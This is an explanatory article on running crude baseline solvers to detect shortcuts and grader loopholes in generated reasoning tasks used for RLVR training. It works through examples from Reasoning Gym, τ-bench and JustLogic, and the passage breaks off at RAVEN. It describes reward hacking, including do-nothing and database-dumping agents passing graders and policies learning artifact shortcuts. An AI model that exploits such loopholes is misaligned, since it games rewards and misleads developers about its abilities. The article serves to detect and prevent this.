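# Cheap baseline solvers as a check for shortcuts in generated reasoning tasks

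## What does it mean for a generated task to be solvable by a shortcut?

A generated reasoning task is a problem, such as a logic puzzle or a list of numbers to sort, that one computer program writes and another can mark. Developers train large language models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the marking program scores the model's answers and the training algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely. Nobody has to write the problems or the answer key by hand, so developers can generate as many as they need. But the marking program normally checks only the final answer, and for some tasks a simple rule can produce that answer without the intended reasoning. Such a rule is a shortcut, and a model trained on those tasks may learn it instead of the reasoning. To check for shortcuts before training, developers can run a baseline solver, which answers the problems with a crude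 method such as a lookup or a greedy search. A high score suggests that the task can be solved by a shortcut.

### A generator, a verifier and one instance

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) is an open library of over 100 such tasks, from algebra and graph problems to Sudoku and Rubik's cubes. Each task has a generator, which is a program that produces problems from a random seed and a few difficulty settings, and a verifier, which determines whether an answer earns reward. In Reasoning Gym the verifier is a program, though elsewhere it can be a language model. An instance is a single generated problem together with its reference answer or checking rule.

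The library takes a few lines of code to use. The example on its page in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, generates ten instances of a task called `leg_counting` with the seed 42. Each instance has a question, an answer and some metadata. The `score_answer` method marks answers, and it can't just compare strings because tasks like Rubik's cube have many correct solutions.

In one instance of `knights_knaves`, a task about liars and truth-tellers, the prompt describes an island of sages, who always tell the truth, and fools, who always lie. Two inhabitants speak. Zoey says "Riley is a fool", and Riley says "Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage". The model must say who is which, using wording that the prompt specifies. The intended reasoning is a small proof by cases. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool, but Riley's remark would then be true, which is impossible for a fool. So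 Zoey is a fool, which makes Riley a sage, and that is the reference answer. Only four replies are possible, so the chance level, meaning the accuracy of guessing at random or of always giving the most common answer, is at least 25%.

Most of the difficulty settings are numbers. `knights_knaves` has two islanders in the library's easy configuration and three in the hard one. `spiral_matrix`, which asks for the entries of a square grid in spiral order, uses grids with sides of 2 to 10 in the easy configuration and 25 to 50 in the hard one.

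### How a reward changes the model

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a training recipe for language models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method scored answers with a learned reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. Developers often pair it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

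One GRPO update starts from a single prompt. The trainer samples a group of responses to it from the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a distribution over responses. Reasoning Gym's example configuration samples eight. The verifier scores each response, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. Let $\mu$ be the mean reward in a group of $G$ responses, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of those rewards. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

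$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the response receives the same $A_i$. Responses above the group mean become more likely, and responses below it less likely. (The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy, and often penalises drift from the starting model.)

If rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(k/G)(1-k/G)}$, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. When three of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65. So a lone success on a hard instance gets a much larger advantage than a success on an instance the policy usually solves, regardless of how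 the policy reached the answer.

When all eight responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that this happens both when all responses are correct and when all are wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, regardless of how many responses were wrong. Some training systems therefore discard these prompts and sample others. Reasoning Gym's own training runs add a 0.2 bonus for correct formatting to the 1.0 for a correct answer, so eight correct answers can still produce an update if only some are correctly formatted, but that update is unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

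### Easy instances, shortcuts and loopholes

A crude solver or a model can score high for several reasons, and people who build these tasks need to distinguish these reasons because the fixes differ.

Sometimes an instance is simply easy. A two-by-two spiral takes three moves: right, down, left. The intended reasoning is short, but a solver that follows it is doing the same thing it would do on a larger grid. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) made this a design rule for their suite of 400 generators: solving a lower-difficulty problem must be reducible to solving a harder one from the same generator. For example, a solver that can sort $N+1$ numbers can sort $N$. Practice on such easy instances still uses the intended reasoning, though it may not be very useful.

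A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on a generator's output without the intended reasoning, and that fails when the output distribution changes. Reasoning Gym unintentionally provides an example in `acre`, a task about inferring which objects set off a detector. The library describes the task as judging *new* combinations of objects from earlier observations. But in the instance printed in the paper, the first of six observations is that a yellow rubber cylinder turns the light on, and the test case is also a yellow rubber cylinder. A solver can find the matching observation and copy its result without any causal inference. If the generator never tested a combination that appears among the observations, this lookup would find no match.

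Copying the matching line is good reasoning for that one instance, and a person would do it too. If repeats turn up once in a thousand instances, they are simply easy instances and not a concern. The lookup is a shortcut when it succeeds often enough across the generator's output to replace the inference. Running it over a few thousand instances could show how often `acre` produces such repeats, which one printed example cannot.

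In both cases the answer is correct, whereas a verifier loophole lets a wrong or empty answer pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which one chain of checks accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A model that replies 20,001 when the sum is 20,000 gets full marks. A better generator would not fix this loophole. The shortcut in `acre` is different because "on" is the right answer, so a better verifier would not remove it.

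Loopholes can be hard to count. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming problems with an ordinary test suite and with a hardened one. With the ordinary suite, 8.82% of the rewarded responses were apparent false positives, programs that passed the tests used for reward but failed stricter ones. An audit found that only about 48% of these were verifiably wrong, with an uncertainty interval of 36% to 61%. The rest included acceptable code that a defective stricter test had rejected and runs that had timed out.

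The literature does not use any of these terms consistently. *ContextRL* (2026), on models that read both images and text, describes a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model picks the correct option, but its reasoning wrongly treats two facing south poles as attracting. *ContextRL* calls this a "false positive" and "reward hacking", and *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical model trained with multiple-choice questions, similarly uses the term "false positive verification". Gupta and Joshi are more careful and say that whether such a response counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted the reward to track. The verifier made a mistake if the reward was meant to track valid reasoning, but not if it was meant to track only a correct final answer. The magnet answer is probably not a shortcut, because a derivation that reaches the right option by luck is not a rule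 that will do so again.

### Why the reward cannot separate the routes

GRPO's advantage formula does not depend on how a response reached its answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states formally that all correct responses in a group share one advantage and all incorrect responses share another. A careful derivation and a copied line therefore get the same advantage if both are correct, and GRPO applies it to every token in both.

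The reward pushes the policy toward whichever route is more reliable on this generator, even though the formula has no information about which route a response took. Suppose the policy answers an `acre` instance eight times. Four responses copy the matching line and are all correct. The other four try to work out which objects matter, and two of them get the wrong answer. Six of the eight are correct, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The copying responses average +0.58 and the reasoning responses average −0.58. If a model is still bad at the intended reasoning, the crude rule may well be more reliable. Once all eight responses copy, every advantage is zero, so this instance does nothing to move the policy back toward the intended reasoning.

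Raising the difficulty may not help. Zeng and colleagues' system moves a generator to harder problems when the policy reaches 90% accuracy on the current level, but that threshold also depends only on the number of correct answers. If a shortcut works as well on large instances as on small ones, the difficulty can keep rising while the policy learns nothing more.

The written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model used a shortcut, either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy on the Reasoning Gym task `manipulate_matrix` can rise while the reasoning text shrinks to a vague plan.

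One response is to reward the steps as well. *DeepSeekMath* explored this under the name process supervision, giving a reward at the end of each reasoning step. But the steps then need a judge, usually another model, which introduces new loopholes. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the reward gained by training against a step-scoring model. Final-answer rewards remain attractive because they take little compute and a well-built verifier usually grades the answer correctly.

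### One regularity, repeated without limit

An accidental clue in a hand-written collection may be confined to a few questions, but a generator spreads such clues much more widely. Zeng and colleagues define a training environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier, and they note that the generator program defines an *implicit* distribution over problems. The distribution is implicit because it follows from the program's random draws, loops and rejected attempts, which a programmer can easily write without noticing how they affect the answers. A generator artifact is a regularity that this process leaves in the instances. Shortcuts exploit these artifacts, and fresh seeds reproduce them because they come from the program itself.

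Some of these regularities are deliberate and reasonable. In Reasoning Gym's example training configuration, the task `binary_alternation` sets `p_solvable` to 0.9, which, judging by the name, makes nine in ten instances solvable. A policy can therefore skip checking whether a solution exists and lose only about a tenth of the reward by doing so.

Stojanovski and colleagues argue that procedural generation eliminates memorisation concerns because no two generated instances are identical. Taken literally, this is false for the default factorisation task. It draws whole numbers from 2 to 1,000, so a run of a few thousand instances must repeat some. The larger problem is that a shortcut can exploit a repeated pattern even when no instance repeats. A million `acre` prompts could all be different, and a lookup could still answer every one whose test case appeared earlier in the prompt. The library's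 design principles also call for large solution spaces, partly to discourage reward hacking. Sudoku fits this principle well, but `acre` has three possible answers and the two-person `knights_knaves` has four.

Even a small experiment can expose a policy to an artifact many times. The example configuration runs 500 training steps with 32 prompts each and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 16,000 prompts and 128,000 responses. An artifact present in a tenth of the instances would appear in about 1,600 prompts. An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because held-out instances from the same generator carry the same artifact and a policy that relies on it will score well on them too. The problem becomes visible only when the distribution changes, which may be after training is over.

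Running baseline solvers before training shows which instances they get right, but success on many instances does not necessarily predict what training will exploit. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. A rule might solve every instance from a generator but never appear in a sampled group, so it would never be rewarded. Training may instead exploit a rule that solves only a modest share of the instances, if that rule is the first thing the policy tries.

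## Which cheap solvers are run, and what does each detect?

To check a generator, a developer draws two batches of instances from different seeds, fits a baseline solver on one batch and uses the verifier to score the solver's answers on the other. Solvers differ mainly in how much of the instance they receive, which ranges from nothing for the weakest to the whole prompt, or even the random draws used to generate it, for the strongest.

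### Guessing, and doing nothing

A random guesser picks uniformly from the allowed answers. If a question lists $m$ options, the guesser's expected accuracy is $1/m$, so there is no need to run it. The most-common-answer solver finds the most frequent reference answer in the first batch and gives it every time. Neither solver uses the prompt, so a high score can only come from a small or uneven set of answers.

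These scores are mostly useful as a floor. *MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.62% for random choice and 26.58% for the most frequent choice on its test questions, which combine text and images. One model with 11 billion parameters scored 23.92%, lower than it would have scored by always giving the most frequent choice.

Counting answers separately for each question type helps. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines VSI-Bench, which uses templated questions to test spatial reasoning about videos. Over half of its counting questions have the answer 2, which a count pooled across question types could easily miss.

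An interactive environment may have no single answer to guess, so the equivalent baseline is an agent that acts at random or does nothing. A random agent picks uniformly among the legal actions until the episode ends, and a do-nothing agent returns an empty response. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the verifier counts them as solved if the environment is unchanged at the end.

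In one count, the do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports 5 of 115, about 4%, and explains that those five tasks require no database write and no output.

This is a shortcut if silence counts as refusing the customer, and a verifier loophole if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues cite it as a flaw in both the tasks and the grading. An agent that dumps the entire database into its reply exploits a clearer loophole. It passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks because the grader only searches the reply for a matching string.

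Idle and random agents miss any shortcut that takes a few deliberate steps. Checking whether an agent can pass by always booking the first flight on the list, for example, would require a separate test.

### Position and length

A position rule chooses an answer by where items appear in the prompt and ignores their content. To fit one for multiple-choice questions, the developer counts how often the correct option is A, B, C or D, and the rule always picks the most frequent letter. For a list or a sequence of steps, the rule might always pick the last item.

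Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, use a setup that makes the arithmetic easy. They start with every correct answer in the same position and then randomise the positions for a fraction $\theta$ of the questions. They were studying a model's preference for certain positions, but the same dial shows what a position rule can gain from a dataset. With four options and the correct answer otherwise always at A, "always A" has an expected accuracy of

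$$(1-\theta) + \frac{\theta}{4} = 1 - \frac{3\theta}{4}.$$

If the generator shuffles half of the questions, the rule still scores 62.5%. Its score falls to the 25% chance level only when the generator shuffles all of them.

Sometimes the position cue comes from how the correct answer is defined. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) audits datasets used to test whether a model can identify the step where an agent's run went wrong. In τ-bench, replaying the run can verify a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label is a convention that usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so "always the last step" is almost always right. Among failures with a verified step, the correct answers were in the middle of the runs, and the best position rule scored near chance. The audit also included 2,221 solutions from ProcessBench,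 where the label marks the first wrong step and tends to fall early. An "always last" rule would miss that cue, so a fair test has to fit the position to the data instead of assuming it.

Length rules work the same way but use a cut-off instead of a position. The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured the length of hypotheses in SNLI, a large NLI dataset. About half of those with five words or fewer were entailments, and half of those with at least twelve were neutral. The three labels are roughly equally common, so a rule using these cut-offs is right about half the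 time where it applies, compared with a third by chance.

Position and length rules are easy to interpret, but they miss any cue that depends on content. Shuffling the options usually removes a position cue.

### Hiding part of the input

To build a partial-input solver, the developer removes information that the intended reasoning needs and trains a classifier on the rest. In `acre`, the detector task, the developer could hide the observations and keep only the test objects. If the classifier still does better than always guessing the most common answer, the test objects alone contain a cue to the answer.

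Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to build a partial-input baseline in four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. Retraining matters because a model trained on full inputs may do badly just because part of the input is missing.

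Two 2018 papers on natural language inference (NLI) are usually cited for this idea, but it is older. Researchers had already reported baselines that answered questions about images using only the question. On a task of choosing the right ending to a short story, one classifier had achieved the best results at the time using only the writing style of the two candidate endings.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text by its words and word pairs, on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It scored 67.0%, while always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. The classifier could use cues left by the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They often added a negation when asked to contradict the premise, and often used vaguer words, such as "animal" for "dog", when asked for an entailment.

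At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets. It beat the commonest label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. To look for words that give the label away, they computed

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of the hypotheses containing word $w$ that have label $l$. A value near 1 means that the word practically settles the label.

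Larger models have found only a little more. Feng and colleagues got 70.1% from SNLI hypotheses with BERT, a pretrained language model. So counting words and word pairs had already found most of what BERT could. A more recent version, in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), shows how such a model is fitted. A pretrained encoder called ELECTRA turns the hypothesis into a vector $z$, and one further layer turns that into label probabilities:

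$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Uz + c).$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The premise never enters the calculation.

A good score shows that the visible part of the input contains a cue. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such checks, points out that the score doesn't identify the cue, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a model trained on the full input may not use it.

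A bad score proves even less, because a shortcut may depend on the premise and hypothesis together. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI that encodes each example's label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. If the premise has A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. If the premise has C, B means contradiction. Neither code word reveals the label alone, but the two together determine it. Real data has milder versions of this. When Feng and colleagues also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. That noun looks useless to a person, but adding it solved 15% of the examples the model had failed before.

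The solver can also be too weak to detect a shortcut. One of the ten datasets is about pronouns, and a typical hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". Since the hypothesis repeats the premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun, a person could often judge it without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues expected their solver to do well on this format, but it scored 49.95%, exactly the same as always guessing the most common label.

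### Looking up a similar instance

A nearest-neighbour solver stores the first batch of instances with their answers. For each new instance, it finds the most similar stored ones and copies their answer. It searches the generator's past output, unlike the `acre` lookup, which searched the observations inside a single prompt.

The developer has to choose a distance. For text, a common choice is to turn each prompt into a vector of word counts and use the cosine distance,

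$$d(x, x_i) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot x_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert x_i \rVert},$$

which is 0 when two prompts use the same words in the same proportions. For generator settings it may be simpler to count how many differ. The solver then takes the $k$ stored instances with the smallest distance. If $k = 1$ it copies the one stored answer, and if $k$ is larger it takes a vote. To choose $k$, the developer can try a few values on a held-out part of the first batch.

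The choice of $k$ matters in Reasoning Gym's default factorisation task, which uses numbers from 2 to 1,000. If the draws are uniform, 3,000 stored instances should cover about 95% of the possible numbers. With $k = 1$ and the difference between two numbers as the distance, the solver would answer about 95% of new instances correctly without dividing anything. It would fail on numbers above 1,000, so this is a shortcut. A larger $k$ only lowers accuracy here, because the neighbours of 360 include 359, which is prime, and 361, which is 19 × 19. In other tasks, the stored answers predict new ones imperfectly, and a vote among several neighbours helps.

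The distance should also ignore details that don't affect the answer. Two `knights_knaves` puzzles can be logically identical but look different by raw word counts because they use different names. Replacing the names with "first islander" and "second islander" fixes this, as long as the solver translates the copied answer back into the new puzzle's names.

Success with $k = 1$ suggests repeats or near-repeats, and the developer can read the matching pairs. Feng and colleagues used neighbours this way to explain their classifier's predictions, though not as a solver. In one example, the last noun of the premise was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". When the noun was included, the closest training examples were contradictions, two of them about children smiling at a camera. When it was left out, the closest were entailments about crying boys. The model had apparently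 learned that people in front of cameras don't usually cry.

A lookup does badly when a small edit changes the answer, because the closest stored instance often has a different answer. For example, one extra wall can double the length of the shortest path through a maze. A lookup also can't produce an answer it has never stored, such as the solution to a new Sudoku.

### Greedy and closed-form rules

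For mazes, somebody has to write a rule. Suppose the task asks for the length of the shortest path between two cells of a grid with walls. A cheap rule ignores the walls and gives the grid distance:

$$|x_1 - x_2| + |y_1 - y_2|.$$

The Manhattan distance from (0,0) to (2,0) is 2. If there is a wall at (1,0), the path has to go through (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), so the true length is 4. The rule never overestimates, because walls only make paths longer. It is exact whenever some open path never moves away from the target, which happens often if walls are sparse. Its score therefore depends heavily on the generator's settings, and the developer should run it at every difficulty level.

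A greedy rule builds its answer step by step, always taking whatever looks best at that moment. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a language model write hundreds of generators, one of which asks for the cheapest route across a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Their sample grid is:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

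The greedy rule always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lower value, taking 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7 and 2, for a total of 25. The best route takes 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7 and 2, for a total of 24. The verifier computes the exact minimum, so the greedy answer scores zero on this grid. It might be correct on another grid, and only a run over many instances would show how often. Work by He and colleagues uses a language model to judge whether sample questions contain loopholes that bypass the reasoning. A greedy solver's success rate would measure how often one such loophole works.

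Rules like these usually don't need to be fitted to data. The developer reads the generator's code and looks for patterns that reveal the answer. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for their own generator, which writes a paragraph of premises and then a statement to label true, false or uncertain. True and false statements repeat or negate the paragraph's conclusion, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere. One rule therefore answers "uncertain" if the statement's content doesn't appear in the paragraph, and otherwise uses the negation wording to choose between true and false. This rule scores 71.8% without any deduction.

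A successful hand-written rule identifies exactly what the shortcut is, which no partial-input score can do. But such rules only detect shortcuts that someone thought to test. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody could list all the ways to cheat, and that anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

### Small classifiers, and fitting them to the test set

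A small classifier learns how features supplied by the developer relate to the answer, so the developer doesn't have to write the rule. The features might be word counts or generator settings such as grid size and number of walls. A common choice for text is TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF counts words but gives less weight to those that appear in most prompts. Logistic regression uses the same softmax formula as the hypothesis-only model, with the weighted word counts in place of $z$. Another option is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

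Giving a solver more input can lower its accuracy. On Chen and colleagues' logic questions, TF-IDF with logistic regression reached 63.2% from the statement alone but only 38.4% when they added the paragraph. The overlap rule compares the two texts, but a weighted sum of word counts can't represent whether a word appears in both. The extra words probably also made the cue in the statement harder to detect.

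These classifiers normally learn from a separate training batch. Brown and colleagues fit them to the test set itself, because many benchmarks come without training data and because a finished test set can have quirks that its source doesn't. In this method, which they call a Test-set Stress-Test, they split the test set into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. The score is the probability the model gives the correct option, or a measure of closeness if the answer is a number.

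The main solver is Qwen2-7B, a language model that is given the text of the questions and options but no images. It scores 24.7% on VSI-Bench before being fitted to the test set and 42.7% after. The 18-point gain comes from patterns the model learned from the test set rather than from what it already knew. On MMStar, whose makers had already removed questions that models could answer without the image, the model started at 24.2% and gained only 5.4 points. A test without fitting would have rated the two benchmarks about the same.

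They also fit a random forest, which trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and is easier to interpret. For questions about the size of an object, nearly all of its predictive power came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the other questions. Dishwashers, for example, are all roughly the same size, so the video adds little information.

Features like this average can leak the answer if the developer computes them carelessly. To check for this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers of the held-out questions. If any feature changes, it was computed from them. Related questions can also leak answers when some are used for training and others are held out. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about one scene in the same part of the data, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Someone testing a maze generator that asks several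 questions about each maze should also keep those questions together.

A developer who has the generator can usually fit a solver to fresh instances rather than to the set itself, since fresh instances contain the same artifacts. Fitting to the set makes more sense after filtering, because discarding instances, say a fifth of 20,000, may leave a pattern that fresh instances would not contain.

A classifier's score is only a lower bound on the score a stronger solver could get from the same information. The choice of solver also matters a lot, because the language model and the forest flagged mostly different questions.

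### Why the generator's hidden parameters give an upper bound

A developer can bound the problem from above by giving the solver more information than a model will ever get. He et al. describe a generator as a program that first draws the parameters $s$ of an instance, such as the numbers in a grid, and then uses a function $O$ to turn them into the prompt $O(s)$.

A text-only solver $f$ works from the prompt, so its answer is $f(O(s))$. Now define a second solver $g$ that receives the parameters, writes out the prompt itself and applies $f$:

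$$g(s) = f(O(s)).$$

It gives the same answer as $f$ on every instance, so it has the same accuracy. Every text-only solver therefore has an equally accurate counterpart that works from the parameters, so the best parameter solver is at least as accurate as the best text-only one. If the program makes more random choices while writing the prompt, such as picking names or synonyms, $s$ has to include those too.

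This bound is useful only if the developer limits the solver's computation, because a solver with the parameters can otherwise usually solve the problem. But the limit weakens the guarantee. A small decision tree on grid size and wall count can't imitate a rule about the wording of the prompt, and the fitted tree may not be the best one. A parameter solver's failure is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that no shortcut based on those parameters works with little computation.

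A high score may also exaggerate the problem. Some generators choose the answer first and build the puzzle around it, so the parameters contain the answer and the solver scores 100%. Leaving the answer out of the parameters is sensible, although strictly it breaks the guarantee, since the prompt may depend on the answer. Other parameters, such as the sequence of moves that scrambled a Rubik's cube, may be very hard to recover from the text.

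Running the same rule with and without the hidden information is most informative. The overlap rule from Chen and colleagues scores 71.8% on the text, and 79.6% when it can use the generator's table of which sentence expresses which proposition. The text version scores 7.8 points lower because it misjudges whether two differently worded sentences express the same proposition. A language model is better at recognising paraphrases than a word-matching program, so a model using this shortcut could plausibly score between the two.

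### A language model that has to answer at once

The strongest cheap solver is a language model that gets the full prompt but may not write out any reasoning. The developer asks for only the answer and caps the output length, with no fitting required. Brown and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o, allowing at most ten tokens per answer, but they also withheld the images. GPT-4o got 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark whose questions combine images with specialist knowledge.

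In that case the correct answers seem to have come mostly from prior knowledge, because fitting Qwen2-7B to the text of the same questions barely improved its results. Prior knowledge helps less on many generated puzzles, but a correct immediate answer can still come from either a cue or the intended reasoning, if that reasoning is short enough for the network to do internally. A cue is more likely if immediate answers stay accurate when the difficulty is raised and the intended reasoning gets much longer.

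It also helps to compare a model's immediate answers with its answers after written reasoning, though the gap varies by model. On their logic questions, Chen and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.8% to 65.6%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 53.0% to 51.8%. This comparison is rough because the models may have written some reasoning even with the plain prompt. When written reasoning doesn't improve the score, either the task doesn't need it or the model is bad at it, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

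The method suits tasks with short answers, unlike `spiral_matrix`, where writing out the answer is most of the work. A ten-token cap would cut the answer off, and a higher cap would let the model do the task one entry at a time.

This solver can be the model that the developer is about to train. If it answers correctly without written reasoning, it can earn reward that way from the start of training.

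## What have these solvers found in generated datasets?

One of the most detailed published checks is Chen and colleagues' test of JustLogic, their own set of generated logic questions. Always answering "uncertain", the most common of the three labels, scores 35.0% on the 1,050 test questions. The overlap rule, which mainly looks for the statement's content in the paragraph of premises, scores 71.8%, or 79.6% with the generator's table of sentences. Another rule, which does not use the paragraph, scores 66.4%. Human participants averaged 73.0%. Of the ten language models that Chen and colleagues tested, six scored below the overlap rule without the table and seven scored below it with the table.

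### Two artifacts in one generator

The two rules work because the generator writes its uncertain statements differently from the others, in two separate ways.

True and false statements reuse the paragraph's conclusion. For an uncertain statement, the generator picks a sentence on the same topic from a database of about a million simple sentences. It skips any sentence the argument already uses, since reusing one could make the label wrong, but this also lets word overlap reveal the label. The longest run of words that a statement shares with its paragraph averages 10.4 words for true statements, 10.3 for false ones and 2.5 for uncertain ones. Overlap alone separates uncertain statements from the rest with 89.2% accuracy, or 98.1% with the generator's table.

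The other artifact is in the wording of the statement itself. The generator normally wraps a proposition in a template such as "The claim that x holds true", but it often copies an uncertain statement straight from the database. Only 37.9% of uncertain statements have a template around them, compared with 94.2% of true ones and 99.1% of false ones. A solver can therefore answer "uncertain" whenever there is no template. The test set is 32.8% true, 32.3% false and 34.9% uncertain, so the solver separates uncertain from the rest with an accuracy of

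$$0.328 \times 94.2\% + 0.323 \times 99.1\% + 0.349 \times 62.1\% \approx 84.6\%,$$

which matches the figure that Chen and colleagues report.

Both rules separate true from false statements by looking for negation, such as "does not reflect reality". The generator negates 30% of conclusions to begin with, and in those cases the true statement contains the negation, so this cue should be right about 70% of the time. The overlap rule with the table does score between 71% and 72% on both true and false statements.

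The two artifacts need separate fixes. If the generator took its uncertain statements from the paragraph, the overlap rule would stop working, but the missing templates would still reveal many answers.

Chen and colleagues had also run a partial-input test, hiding the paragraph from a language model to check that general knowledge didn't help. The model scored 40.0% on FOLIO, a hand-written logic dataset where chance is 33.3%, but they saw no such advantage on JustLogic. Yet the TF-IDF classifier reached 63.2% from the statements alone. It had trained on other JustLogic questions and could learn what a missing template meant, while the language model had no examples to learn from.

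A truth-table check confirmed 6,972 of the dataset's 7,000 labels, so checking the labels for correctness would not have revealed either artifact.

### How models do when the rule is wrong

Chen and colleagues re-scored the models on only the questions that the overlap rule gets wrong, to see how much the rule might explain. This required no new model runs.

| | All questions (%) | Questions the rule gets wrong (%) | Expected from the label mix (%) |
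|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 55.1 | 58.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 49.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| People | 73.0 | 77.8 | – |

GPT-5.5 loses 5.6 points and Llama3-70B loses 15.5, while people gain 4.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the artifact substantially inflates the weaker models' scores but has very little effect on the strongest model's.

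But part of the drop occurs because uncertain statements, on which every model does best, make up a smaller share of the re-scored questions. Llama3-70B, for example, gets 96.2% of uncertain statements right but only 40.1% of false ones. The rule is right on 85.3% of uncertain statements and only about 65% of the others, so uncertain statements make up about 18% of the questions it gets wrong, which are the ones re-scored, compared with 35% of the full test. The models would therefore score lower on the re-scored questions even if none of them had ever used overlap.

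The last column of the table estimates this effect by applying each model's accuracy on each label to the new mix of labels. The estimate assumes the re-scoring used the text version of the rule. The change in mix accounts for about half of Llama3-70B's drop, and for all of the drop in Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two weakest models. DeepSeek R1 has the largest drop left over, at almost 12 points. Even that could be because the statements on which the rule fails, true ones with a negation and false ones without, may simply be harder to reason about.

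The human gain is too small to mean much. Eighteen people gave seven answers each, 126 in total. The rule was probably wrong on about 35 of those, so a gain of 4.8 points amounts to fewer than two answers.

Chen and colleagues also paired each statement with a paragraph from a different question, which makes "uncertain" the right answer. GPT-4o-mini gave that answer every time. This suggests that it wasn't relying on the templates alone, since the statements still contained them. It could still have been relying on overlap, because the overlap rule would also give "uncertain" when the paragraph doesn't match. GPT-4o-mini also tends to answer "uncertain" in general, choosing it for 67.7% of the ordinary questions.

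### When the wrong options point to the right one

In a multiple-choice task, the options can contain a clue to the answer even if the question doesn't. A well-known case is RAVEN, a generated dataset modelled on an intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and the solver must find the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options.

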